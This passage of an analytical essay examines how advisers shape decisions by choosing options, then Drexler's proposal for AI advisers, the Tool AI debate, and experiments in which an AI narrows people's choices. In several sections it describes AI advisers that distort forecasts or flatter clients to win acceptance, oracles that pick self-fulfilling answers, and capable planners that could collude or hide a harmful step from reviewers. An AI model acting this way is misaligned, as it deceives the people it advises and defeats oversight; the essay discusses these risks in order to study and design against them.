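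A dire forecast strengthens the adviser's position. If the leader comes to believe that doing nothing would be as bad as missing the ideal by 40, even 70 becomes acceptable. The forecast has this effect even if it is honest, as McChrystal's warning of failure probably was.

If the adviser instead offers 10, 40 and 85, the options are 20, 10 and 55 away from the leader's ideal, so the leader picks 40. That is much better than 60, but it is better because the adviser chose to be moderate. With 10 as the only serious rival, the adviser could have replaced 40 with 49 and still won. If someone else adds 25 to the list, which is only 5 away from the ideal, the adviser has to offer less than 35 to win. The best competing option limits the adviser, no matter how many poor ones are on the list. An AI system that writes the list of options, as in Eric Drexler's proposal for AI advisers, would have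 the same influence.

Repeated proposals can give an agenda-setter still more power over a legislature. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that, under broad conditions, a setter who can adapt each new proposal to the votes so far gets their favourite outcome, whatever the starting point. This result depends on having several voters, because a different majority can back each proposal. A single leader who knows what they want can stop at 30,000 troops, as Obama did when Gates asked for more.

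In this model the 85 is irrelevant, because a leader with a fixed ideal of 30 would choose 40 with or without it. Real people often have no fixed ideal, and an extreme option can then make the option next to it more attractive, which psychologists call the compromise effect. In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) asked one group to choose between cameras priced at about 170 and 240 dollars, and the group split evenly. A second group could also choose a camera at 470 dollars. In that group, 57% chose the 240-dollar camera, and the rest divided about equally between the other two. Adding the third camera increased the 240-dollar camera's share, which cannot happen if people pick the highest available item on a fixed ranking.

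Choosing the middle option is sometimes reasonable. Someone who knows little about cameras may take the range of prices as a clue to what is normal, and a president may do the same with troop numbers. But the clue is worthless if the adviser chose the ends of the range to make the middle look good.

Long before 2009, officials joked about papers that gave the president only one real option. In his memoir *White House Years* (1979), Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's former national security adviser, complained that such papers put the real option in the middle. In his example, the president could choose nuclear war, the present policy or surrender.

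The compromise effect may also explain why Cartwright's hybrid option mattered even though Obama never adopted it. When the options ranged from 11,000 to 85,000 troops, 40,000 was the moderate choice. After Mullen ruled out 85,000 and the hybrid joined the list, the realistic range was 20,000 to 40,000, with 30,000 in the middle. This is a guess, because Obama had other reasons for choosing 30,000.

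### Multiple advocacy and its costs

The political scientist Alexander George had proposed a remedy decades earlier. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (George, 1972), he argued that leaders should turn the rivalry between departments into organised debate. Leaders have to ensure every option worth considering has an advocate, make up for differences in the advocates' resources, and correct faults in the process before they distort the choice. George distinguishes this from ordinary bureaucratic infighting, in which nobody makes sure the debate is balanced.

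George lists nine such faults, and several fit the Afghanistan review closely. An unpopular option may have no advocate, as would have happened to the hybrid if Cartwright had obeyed Mullen. Advisers may settle their differences privately and present a united recommendation. A plan's supporters may be the only people who have tested its assumptions.

Destler (1972) replied with a comment on the idea's limits and drawbacks, and the 2009 review shows some of them. The review took nine long meetings with the president, during a war that the generals said they might lose within a year. It also damaged working relationships. Karl Eikenberry, the ambassador in Kabul, sent a cable opposing the troop increase. White House officials had encouraged him to write it, but Mullen called it a betrayal. Eikenberry and McChrystal then had to carry out the policy together. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy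 Making*, a reassessment after three decades of research, describes both destructive conflict and excessive conformity as dangers for presidents.

Resources are also hard to equalise. McChrystal had a team of planners working seven days a week, while Biden had a few aides and one sympathetic general. The person who runs the debate may also take a side. Moens studied four foreign-policy decisions from Jimmy Carter's presidency and concluded that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had changed from a broker between the departments into an advocate.

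*Rejoinder to "Comment" by I. M. Destler* (George, 1972) cites cases in which multiple advocacy had been useful, including the Indochina crisis of 1954 and the Cuban missile crisis. These examples show that it can work, but not how often it helps, because George was looking for cases in its favour.

### What a leader can do

A leader can get much of the benefit of a full debate without staging one. The most useful step is to ask for options from sources that do not share a superior or an interest in the result, before they have agreed on a common position. The service chiefs were more helpful to Obama than another paper from McChrystal's headquarters would have been. Rival sources also need enough staff and information to turn an objection into a plan. Heads of government who consult chatbots can get a second list of options in a minute, but it may rest on the same published reports as the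 first.

It helps to state the goal, budget and time limit before asking for options, and to require options that differ in method as well as size. Each option should be presented by someone who believes in it. Mullen, for example, had tried to suppress the hybrid option, and he presented it to Obama without much enthusiasm.

A leader can also ask each adviser privately what smallest version of their plan they could accept, and what they would do if the plan they preferred were impossible. Petraeus had an answer to the first question in October, and McChrystal gave a useful answer to the second as soon as Obama asked.

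## Drexler's proposal for AI advisers that offer options

Obama's generals wanted him to accept a particular plan, and this affected which options they showed him and how they described the alternatives. Developers choose what to reward when they train an AI system, so in principle they could build an adviser that gains nothing when the client accepts a plan. Drexler (2019) recommends this in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report he wrote at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute to challenge the assumption that highly capable AI must be a single agent with its own goals. He suggests that people could instead use many AI systems that each perform a limited service, such as advising on strategy.

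### Why leaders would keep the decision

Drexler expects AI to take over decisions in which speed matters most, such as guiding missiles or trading shares, because anyone who keeps a human in charge of them will lose to someone who doesn't. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and allow more time, and people often disagree about what would count as success. People have time to deliberate even about nuclear strategy, which includes immediate counterstrikes, because they plan the response in advance. American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades.

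Drexler writes, "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options." A leader can therefore use the system's ability without handing over the choice. When time is short, the leader can scan the options and pick by instinct. The US Air Force trials described later help to assess this kind of choice. Handing over the decision would bring little extra benefit and a growing risk, unless the leader is very confident that the system will choose as people would want.

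Drexler concludes that senior people will keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged", perhaps by more powerful people who no longer trust them. That exception could matter a great deal in business. If a chief executive keeps rejecting the plan that the AI system ranks highest and the company does worse as a result, the board may question whether it should keep paying a person to choose.

A system that makes good decisions won't necessarily offer good options. If it ranks plans by a single score, its ten best plans for a furniture chain may be the same plan with ten different opening dates.

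Drexler would have the adviser offer options with different mixtures of cost, benefit and risk, and judge them by Pareto criteria rather than a single score, because human preferences may not fit any known or consistent formula. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other available option is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Suppose a retail chain is considering a new shop that costs 8 million euros and brings in 5 million a year, a rented corner of a department store that costs 2 million and brings in 2 million, and a franchise that costs 3 million and brings in 2 million. The shop and the corner are both Pareto-optimal, because the shop brings in more and the corner costs less. The franchise is not, because the corner brings in as much for less. The adviser can therefore drop the franchise without knowing how the head of the chain weighs cost against income.

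### Rewarding results only if the client accepts

Suppose plan A would be worth 10 to a client, who accepts it 30% of the time, and plan B would be worth 6, with a 90% chance of acceptance. A rejected plan is worth nothing. If developers reward an adviser for the results it produces, its score for each plan is:

expected result = chance of acceptance × result if accepted

This gives 3 for A and 5.4 for B, so the adviser recommends B. It could instead oversell A. Once exaggeration raises A's chance of acceptance above 54%, A scores more than B, and each further percentage point adds 0.1 to its score. Drexler expects such an adviser to at least distort its estimates of costs, benefits and risks so that fallible clients adopt the plan it ranks first.

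If developers instead reward the results an option would have if accepted, A scores 10 and B scores 6, so the adviser recommends A. The chance of acceptance no longer affects the score, so the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating. Drexler does not claim that this argument is original, and he is clear that it addresses only manipulation. A plan can still achieve the stated goal in a harmful way, and preventing that depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed.

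The change can leave the client worse off when the adviser names only one plan. The client then gets 3 on average from the adviser that recommends A and 5.4 from the one that recommends B. A human adviser who knew the client would probably reject A might well suggest B, and most people would consider this tactful.

Offering both plans removes most of this conflict. Suppose everyone who would accept A would also accept B, but prefers A. Then 30% of clients take A, 60% take B and 10% take neither, so the average value is 0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 6.6. Drexler's training method therefore works much better with an option set than with a single recommendation.

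### How acceptance can still affect the score

"Results given acceptance" can mean what would happen if the client adopted a plan, or the average result in the cases where clients did adopt it. The two differ when clients adopt a plan mainly in good times.

Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely, and the furniture chain would earn 9 million in a boom and 1 million in a slump if it changed nothing. A new delivery system would add 3 million either way. The head of the chain always accepts it, so earnings after acceptance average 8 million. A new logo would add only 1 million, but the adviser words the proposal so that the head accepts it only in a boom. Earnings after acceptance then average 10 million. Training on these averages would favour the logo, although the delivery system adds 3 million on average and the logo, adopted half the time, adds 0.5 million.

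Drexler's argument depends on the first meaning. Developers would have to estimate how much each plan changes the result, regardless of why the client accepted it. Random assignment would give them data that clients' reasons for choosing a plan don't skew, as it did for the refugee programmes that Bastani and colleagues examined, but few executives will let chance decide whether they open a shop.

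Wording can also change how well people carry out a plan. A manager who believes the new shop cannot fail may work harder, or may neglect to prepare for trouble. The adviser then gains from whichever description leads to the better result after the plan is adopted, even if it is false.

Scoring a whole set of options is a further difficulty, because Drexler gives no formula for it. If developers rewarded the adviser for the result of whichever option the client picks, the adviser would do best to leave B out, or to surround A with alternatives no client would choose. The average result among clients who accept something is about 7.3 (6.6 ÷ 0.9) when A and B are both listed, but 10 when A is listed alone. To avoid this incentive, developers would have to score each option separately, as if the client had adopted it, and use another rule to decide which options appear.

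### Choosing three options from a thousand

Pareto criteria can't provide that rule, because they eliminate few plans when there are many things to compare. If a thousand plans have independent random scores on each criterion, an average of only 7 or 8 are Pareto-optimal with two criteria, about 157 with five, and about 765 with ten. Even more plans are Pareto-optimal when the criteria conflict, as cost and quality usually do.

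Whoever reduces 765 plans to three has the same agenda control as the generals had in 2009. An adviser could choose three plans that all involve opening a shop, and each would pass Drexler's test. Whoever chooses the criteria has similar influence. The franchise that lost to the department-store corner becomes Pareto-optimal again if someone adds "needs no staff of our own" as a criterion.

Drexler partly answers this in his discussion of AI systems for engineering design. He suggests that models of what people approve and disapprove of could be used to remove options with predictable and seriously bad side effects, while the system asks users what they want. This would help, but the approval model would then determine much of the selection. The client could make the selection more transparent by setting the rule beforehand, for example by asking for the cheapest plan, the plan that is easiest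 to reverse, and the best plan that doesn't involve opening a shop.

Choosing from a menu of options, even a fair one, conveys little about the client's preferences. Picking one of three plans conveys at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. A critic of Drexler's later work calculated that even a choice among four billion proposals conveys only 32 bits, while a detailed plan contains thousands. The critic suggested that people instead repeatedly say which of two proposals is better while the system revises them. Nutt's most successful buyers refined their requests in a similar way.

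### Whether developers can train such an adviser

If the client weighs the options, the adviser's main job is to forecast what each would lead to, and developers would naturally reward it for accuracy. That reward creates a different incentive to influence the client. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes discuss this incentive for "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. If a widely trusted oracle predicts that share prices will rise, people buy and prices do rise. A prediction of a fall would also have come true. An oracle rewarded for accuracy can therefore gain by choosing the answer that makes the world easier to predict.

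The furniture chain could have the same problem. If the adviser forecasts that a new shop will struggle, the head may give it a small budget and a weak manager, and the shop then struggles. Forecasts for rejected options are never tested, so an adviser could be too pessimistic about every alternative to its preferred plan without hurting its accuracy record.

Rubi and Johannes call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its own answers. Drexler's argument requires something close to consequence-blindness, which Rubi and Johannes consider ideal for safety. But they think it is unlikely to arise by default and know of no training method that makes it more likely. Historical data contain no cases in which the system's own forecast affected the outcome, so a system that ignores its influence and one that would exploit it can get the same score in training.

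One proposed method hides a small random share of the answers until the outcomes are known and trains the system only on those. This is slow and expensive, and it fails if users who can't see an answer rephrase the question and ask again. Several oracles could also cause problems together, even if each ignored the effects of its own answers. Suppose OpenAI and DeepMind each have an oracle and ask it about the price of computer chips. Each oracle can take the other's published forecast into account, and the two may settle on a self-fulfilling forecast.

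Honest reporting may be the easiest behavior for a system to learn, which is some reason for optimism. Rubi and Johannes point out that an oracle has to estimate the probabilities anyway, and that distorting them for a better score takes extra calculation that doesn't help in training. They also find it plausible that many training methods produce oracles that treat each question in isolation, though nobody can yet guarantee this.

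### Competition rewards appealing advice

Drexler warns that a good training method may not survive in the market. If developers measure success by demand, they have reason to build advisers that appeal to clients, and he expects that the most appealing advice will often be harmful, just as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false.

The earlier example shows how this could happen. Suppose one company's adviser recommends A and another's recommends B. Clients act on A 30% of the time and on B 90% of the time. If clients keep paying only for advice they act on, the second company earns three times as much. Even if neither company trains its system to persuade anyone, customers still reward advice that is more likely to be accepted when they choose which company to pay.

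In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* (2023), an update on his report, Drexler wrote that the scenarios in his discussion of advice "have not (yet) occurred". He meant systems far more capable than the chatbots of 2023, but this kind of manipulation does not require superhuman ability. Sycophancy is a simple way to make advice appealing, and users may not object to it, since participants in the donation experiment rated sycophantic advisers as less manipulative. Later sections examine sycophancy through the use of ChatGPT by Krafton's chief executive.

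Drexler suggests consulting several different advisers that do not collude. An executive can then at least see where they disagree. But if the companies selling the advisers all compete for the same customers, all the advisers may flatter their users. Large buyers such as governments could counter this pressure by choosing advisers based on their forecasting records instead of officials' satisfaction.

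### Tool AI and Yudkowsky's reply

The dispute over advisory AI began well before Drexler's report. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, for assuming that a powerful AI would be an agent. The post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this criticism. Karnofsky's alternative was modelled on Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. Users who dislike the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no reason to trick them.

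In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool reports the calculation in a form people can understand, including the action's likely consequences and other actions that scored well. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all software and leave out the execution.

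A commenter on the post found an ambiguity in the first step. The program might predict what happens if people carry out an action, or what happens if the program recommends it. It might also infer something about the state of the world from people's choice of the action, which is why the logo that the chain adopts only in a boom looks good.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that the reporting step is much harder than it sounds. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a move, but its reasons were a tree of billions of positions. An AI might likewise propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could check whether the protein would fold as the AI predicted. The system has to choose what to tell the user, and if it chooses based on the effect on the user, it is again persuading them.

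Rewarding accurate predictions doesn't solve this. Yudkowsky repeats a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that death is certain, and the patient despairs and ends their life, which fulfills the prediction and eliminates the disease at no cost.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that no planner can examine every possible plan. Computer scientists needed about 30 years to show that any position of a Rubik's Cube can be solved in 20 moves and that some positions need all 20. There is still no practical way to compute the shortest solution for any given position. On harder problems, a planner's answer depends partly on which plans its search method finds. The options a system offers can therefore be skewed even if it has no incentive to influence anyone.

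Karnofsky answered in the comments that programmers could print the plan and answer questions about it using a fixed method that does not select words for their effect on the reader. People would examine the plan, adjust the program if the plan looked dangerous, and repeat this until they trusted the results. They would then carry out the plan by other means. He believed people would learn more from this kind of experiment than from a theory of safe AI worked out in advance.

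He illustrated the method with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI predicts only its own sensory input, using an enormous collection of programs whose meaning its designers would not know, so it would have no readable plan to print.

Language models have since made the reporting step look easier, because they explain plans fluently and answer questions about them. But developers commonly train them on people's ratings of their answers, so readers' reactions have shaped the explanations. This is closer to what Yudkowsky feared than to Karnofsky's fixed method. Karnofsky's emphasis on experiment has held up better, since developers test how these systems behave before anyone relies on them.

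### Gwern's case that agents outcompete tools

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, accepts that tools might be safer but doubts that people will stick with them, because human involvement slows decisions down. If human review takes half the time of a trading decision, speeding up everything else can at most double its speed. Similarly, a board that spends eight weeks on analysis and two on discussion can become at most five times faster with instant analysis, while a rival that also automates the discussion can go faster still.

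Chess is Gwern's most relevant example, because it shows what happens when people choose among options from an AI system. In "advanced chess", human players work with chess programs. For a time, humans added a great deal by choosing among several moves that a program suggested. The programs kept improving, and from around 2007 human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided games. Human players now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

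Drexler's best reply is that chess players agree on what winning means. When the goal is fixed and the program is better at reaching it, human choice can only add errors. But the head of a furniture chain also has to decide how much risk the owning family should bear, and no program can look that up. Human choice should therefore remain valuable longest where people disagree about goals. It could lose value quickly in decisions that owners judge by one number, such as next year's profit.

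Gwern also argues that agents will give better advice than tools. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to work on a problem. It can also refrain from acting, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. This argument is strong against an AI that takes no actions, but weaker against Drexler's proposal, because an adviser could act freely while collecting information and still leave the strategic choice to a person. Karnofsky had already suggested letting a tool take a few safe, pre-approved actions to gather data, with more freedom as people came to trust it. Even this has risks, since an adviser that calls landlords about rents may reveal the chain's plans to a rival.

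Google Maps is less passive than Karnofsky's description suggests. Many drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic it predicts and can make some areas worse for everyone. Strategic advice could have the same effect, because how well a plan works for one client depends on how many others accept the same advice. For example, a city might support one new furniture shop but not four. If four chains consult the same AI system, each may receive a plan to open there that looks sound.

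Leaders' final authority can also become a formality. People check an adviser less as they come to trust it, and Gwern expects them to lose the skill to check it, like drivers who follow satellite navigation. Leaders could then keep the final decision, as Drexler expects, but in practice approve whichever option is listed first. Unthinking approval is harder with four serious options than with one recommendation, but only if the leader reads all four.

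### The open agency model and its critics

Drexler later developed his proposal into what he calls an open agency, in contrast to a single AI agent that does everything. Some AI systems generate many different plans, others criticise them, people choose among them, and other systems carry out limited tasks with budgets and deadlines. The proposal defines roles without limiting how capable the systems that fill them can be. It resembles George's multiple advocacy, but AI proposers and critics cost far less than rival government departments and don't have to work together afterwards.

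Drexler had argued that general agents offered no compelling advantage over a collection of AI services. In his 2023 update he still thought so, but he conceded that language models had made such agents easier to build than he had expected, and that developers would probably build them. They have since done so. Gwern was therefore right that people would want agents, although this does not settle who should make strategic decisions.

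Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, objected that dividing the labour cannot remove the central danger. If every part is too limited to be dangerous, the whole system will be too weak for the hardest tasks. Any part intelligent enough to do the difficult thinking brings back the problem of making AI do what people want. The part that writes the plans is the most obvious example, because a very capable planner might hide a harmful step where no reviewer would notice it.

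Drexler replied that his argument never assumed limited intelligence. He thinks developers can prevent even capable systems from colluding to deceive people. Some systems would compete to propose options, and others would compete to find flaws in them. The systems would differ in knowledge and abilities, and would keep no memory of earlier rounds that they could use to build up cooperation. His update adds that developers can use training and instructions to make language models differ, and need not give the models lasting memory.

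These conditions seem sensible, but systems that do not collude can still make the same mistakes. Three critics that each independently miss 10% of flaws would all miss the same flaw only 0.1% of the time. But if they learned from similar data and share a blind spot that covers 5% of flaws, all three miss at least 5%, fifty times as many. Bastani and colleagues found the same weakness when separate models chose and evaluated decisions. Soares's hidden step would be most dangerous in such a blind spot, and Drexler's reply does not address that case.

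In his more recent essays, Drexler assumes that people will be able to steer very capable AI. *AI Options, not 'Optimism'* defends this assumption as a planning method. It argues that if superintelligent AI can't be steered, no other plan matters, so planners should concentrate on the futures in which it can be and work backwards to what those futures require. This is a reasonable way to find useful projects, but it gives critics no reason to think that steering will succeed.

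*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a summary of two years of these essays, describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity" that people can direct through structured workflows without autonomous agents. A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, an essay by an admirer of his work, complained that a recent article offered big, vague metaphors and explained no mechanism. That complaint is much less fair to the 2019 report, which states its training rule precisely enough for readers to work out where the rule fails.

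## A wildfire game in which an AI narrows the choices

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a formula for deciding which options to show people, which Drexler did not provide. In a game about a forest fire, an AI agent scores every possible move, the system blocks the moves with poor scores, and the player has to choose from the rest. The researchers tested the system on 1,600 people, who played 16,000 rounds.

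### The game and the scores

The forest is a grid of ten by ten tiles, each healthy, burning or burnt. On every turn the player puts out one burning tile, which leaves it burnt, and the other fires may spread to healthy tiles next to them. Each tile has one to nine trees, and the number shows how easily it catches fire. A burning neighbour has a 50% chance per turn of igniting a five-tree tile, so two burning neighbours have a 75% chance. A fire that the player ignores dies after three turns. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left.

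The AI agent is a neural network that learned the game by playing 150,000 simulated rounds. For each burning tile, it estimates how many more tiles will catch fire if the player puts that one out now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The system rescales these estimates so that the best tile scores 1 and the worst 0. It then offers the player the best tile and any others whose scores are within a set margin of it. A margin of 1 lets the player choose any burning tile, while a margin of 0 almost always leaves only one.

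The table uses invented scores for one turn with five burning tiles and a margin of 0.10:

| Burning tile | Further tiles lost if the player puts it out | Rescaled score | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1.00 | Yes |
| B | 21 | 0.95 | Yes |
| C | 22.2 | 0.89 | In about a third of such turns |
| D | 30 | 0.50 | No |
| E | 40 | 0.00 | No |

Tile C appears only some of the time because the system adds a small random bonus to every score except the best. C needs a bonus of at least 0.01 to reach 0.90. On a turn without C, the player sees A and B displayed normally and the other three tiles faded out. The player may pick B because its fire is about to reach a dense patch of trees. The fire then spreads, and the system scores the new board from scratch.

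### Setting the margin

Nobody knows in advance how well people will choose from lists of different lengths, so the researchers had to find the best margin by trial. They designed a bandit algorithm, a program that divides a limited number of trials among alternatives to find the best one. It starts with two ranges of margins, 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1, and tests the midpoint of each in a few games. It drops any range whose results are too far below the best, halves the ranges that remain, and tests each new midpoint in four times as many games. It repeats this until it runs out of games.

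The random bonus helps this search by making results change smoothly as the margin changes, so games at a margin of 0.10 also show roughly what would happen at 0.11. Without the bonus, a tiny change in the margin could suddenly add or remove a tile.

Participants played 400 games at each of about forty fixed margins, and the researchers ran the algorithm on the recorded results afterwards, so it did not control any live games. The algorithm found the best margin and, with the same number of trials, got better results than a method that spread its trials evenly over 100 margins.

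### What the players gained

Players using the system did best with margins between about 0.08 and 0.12. They lost 29.65% less than players without help and 2.31% less than the AI agent playing alone. The researchers measured losses by counting the tiles that caught fire, giving later ones very slightly less weight. For every 100 tiles that unaided players lost, the AI agent lost about 72 and players with the system lost about 70. The AI alone could therefore have produced nearly all of the improvement, and human choice saved about two more tiles.

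Even that two-tile advantage may be slightly overstated. The researchers picked the best margin using the same games they used to measure its advantage, so part of its lead is probably luck, as with the winning city in the optimizer's curse. The difference from the AI agent was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but an ordinary t-test does not account for this selection.

The players saw the same board as the AI agent, so they can't have contributed private knowledge. They must have corrected some of its close decisions. An executive who has private knowledge could add more than these players did.

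### Why a short list can beat one move or all of them

A longer list is more likely to include the best move, but it also gives the player more chances to pick a worse one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten tiles are burning:

| Tiles offered | Best tile is on the list | Player picks it when it is there | Player picks the best tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| 2 | 93% | 90% | 84% |
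| 3 | 97% | 84% | 81% |
| 10 | 100% | 60% | 60% |

Offering two tiles instead of one helps when the AI's second choice is the best one, which happens in 13% of turns. The player picks it nine times out of ten in those turns, a gain of 11.7 percentage points. In the 80% of turns when the AI's first choice is the best one, the player wrongly picks the other tile one time in ten, a loss of 8 points. The second tile is worth offering only because the player can usually tell which of the two is better, since a player who chose between them at random would find the best tile less than half the time.

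When the system offers two tiles, the best one is missing in 7% of turns. If an unaided player would have found it in 60% of those turns, the system forces them into a mistake in about 4% of all turns. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call this counterfactual harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. Using image recognition data, they found that every setting that removed any answers caused some of this harm. The most accurate settings caused it in more than 1% of cases, so a developer who wants a lower rate has to accept more mistakes overall.

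Developers can estimate the harm before anyone uses the system. They record people's unaided answers, then count how often the list would have left out a correct answer. This assumes that shortening a list never confuses people as long as the right answer stays on it, which is plausible but impossible to check directly.

An omission in the wildfire game usually does little harm, because the missing tile can return to the list on the next turn. But a company that never sees the option of renting a corner of a department store may sign a ten-year lease on a shop instead, which is harder to reverse.

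### Prediction sets

The wildfire system grew out of research on questions with one right answer, such as which animal is in a picture. A prediction set is a list of answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate, called the confidence level, and a higher level requires a longer list. In an example from *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025), the set for one patient at 95% confidence contains diseases B and D.

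To build such lists, developers can use a program that gives each possible answer a probability and test it on 120 pictures whose answers they know. For each picture, they subtract the probability of the right answer from 1. They sort the 120 results from smallest to largest and, for 95% confidence, take the 115th. If that result is 0.90, the list for a new picture includes every answer with a probability of at least 10%. A picture that the program rates as 55% dog, 30% cat and 12% bear gets a list of all three. About 95% of the lists will contain the right answer if the new pictures resemble the old ones. This rate is an average, so it can be lower for difficult pictures.

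Such lists often include the right answer when the program's first choice is wrong. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) tested AI models that classify cancers and found the correct label on the list in 79.7% of those cases. No doctors took part, so the figure measures only how often they would have had the chance to correct the error.

*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) proposed requiring people to answer from the list, so that they would not have to judge when to trust the program, and evaluated the idea with simulated experts. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) then tested it on 2,751 people, who gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 blurred pictures in 16 categories. People on their own were right 76.0% of the time, and the program on its own 84.8%. People using lists of the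 best length did better than either.

In another version of the test, people could also choose "Other" and give an answer that was not on the list. This lowered their accuracy at every list length worth using. They sometimes answered correctly when the list lacked the right answer, but more often they answered wrongly when the list included it. Some of these errors came from choosing the wrong item on the list, which people could also have done when restricted to it, so this comparison only partly explains the drop in accuracy.

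A bare list also leaves out how likely the program rated each option. Dog, cat and bear look equally likely on it, although the program rated a dog almost twice as likely as a cat. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined, especially for experts with knowledge of their own. The wildfire lists also come with no guarantee of how often they contain the best move. The researchers chose the margin only because it gave good results.

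### The case for a single recommendation, or for letting the AI act

Since the AI agent achieved most of the improvement alone, an organisation might reasonably leave the players out. In many tasks, this would improve the results as well as save the players' time. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. When the person was better, the combination outperformed the person alone by 0.46.

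One of the experiments shows both patterns with the same design and equally accurate AI advice:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. People who are little better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews can't tell when to overrule it, so the changes they make are close to guesses. As AI systems improve, there will be more tasks like this one, where people can't tell when to overrule the AI.

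Some people rely too much on AI advice, and others discount advice that is right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms. It also cites a study in which recruiters read CVs less carefully and made worse choices when they had a better AI.

Advice can also mislead someone who weighs it carefully. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* shows that AI help can make decisions worse when people treat overlapping information as independent. For example, the head of the furniture chain had good reason not to open the shop despite a favourable survey, because a failure would have cost 50 million euros. Suppose an AI system given the same survey recommends opening it. If the head counts the survey and the recommendation as separate signals,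 the chance of success seems to be 94% instead of 80%, and opening the shop seems to gain about 6.5 million euros on average instead of losing 2 million.

These results support letting the AI act more than they support having it recommend. In over 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the losses came largely from advice that people were free to overrule. People who receive recommendations are sure to match the AI's own performance only if they always follow them. The wildfire players were also weaker than their AI when playing alone, but they outperformed it when they used the system, probably because the system kept their choices close to the AI's judgment.

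A theoretical result lends some support to this. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that, even if two parties both know how confident they should be, a general rule for combining their predictions is reliable only if it in effect leaves the decision to one of them. The proof suggests a workable exception, in which one party decides and the other corrects only obvious errors. For example, an executive could accept an AI system's delivery schedule unless it sends a lorry to a shop that has closed.

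### What studies from 2025 and 2026 add

The 2024 average was less certain than it looked. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone show no clear loss or gain. The optimizer's curse also makes the comparison slightly unfair to the combination, because it is compared with whichever party scored higher in each experiment.

Newer evidence nevertheless shows the loss again. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read experiments with generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations, or by 0.20 without the outliers. The agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers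 checked only 30 at each stage. But the new sample hardly overlaps with the old one, and the results are similar.

The update also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 review had only three experiments of this kind, too few to tell whether dividing the task helped. The update's finding fits the idea of giving the AI the parts where it is stronger, but the researchers ran many such comparisons and treat them as leads for further experiments.

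More informative advice may also help. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), all the AI advisers were right 66% of the time, but they differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers' estimates imply that joint accuracy, compared with the better party alone, rises by about 4 percentage points when the chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one rises from 60% to 80%. The 2024 review found no average benefit from showing confidence, perhaps because confidence was a poor guide to correctness in many of the systems it covered.

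### How far the game resembles strategy

Straitouri and colleagues call their test a "toy" game and warn that it covers only one task. The game suits their method unusually well. Every possible move is on the board, so the AI agent doesn't have to come up with any, whereas a strategic adviser may never think of the best plan. The game can also be repeated as often as needed. The participants played so many games that a company would need almost 300 years to make as many major decisions, at the rate of the German board that Gemünden and Hauschildt studied. A company could tune the length of its option lists this way only for small decisions that it makes every day.

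The larger difference is that everyone in the game wants to save as many tiles as possible. Suppose that tile D in the first table is next to a village. The player might be willing to lose ten more tiles of forest to protect the houses, but the AI agent counts all tiles alike, so D still scores 0.50 and stays off the list. Better estimates of how the fire will spread would not help. To get D onto the list, someone would have to change what the agent counts, or widen the margin to 0.50 and accept a longer list on every turn.

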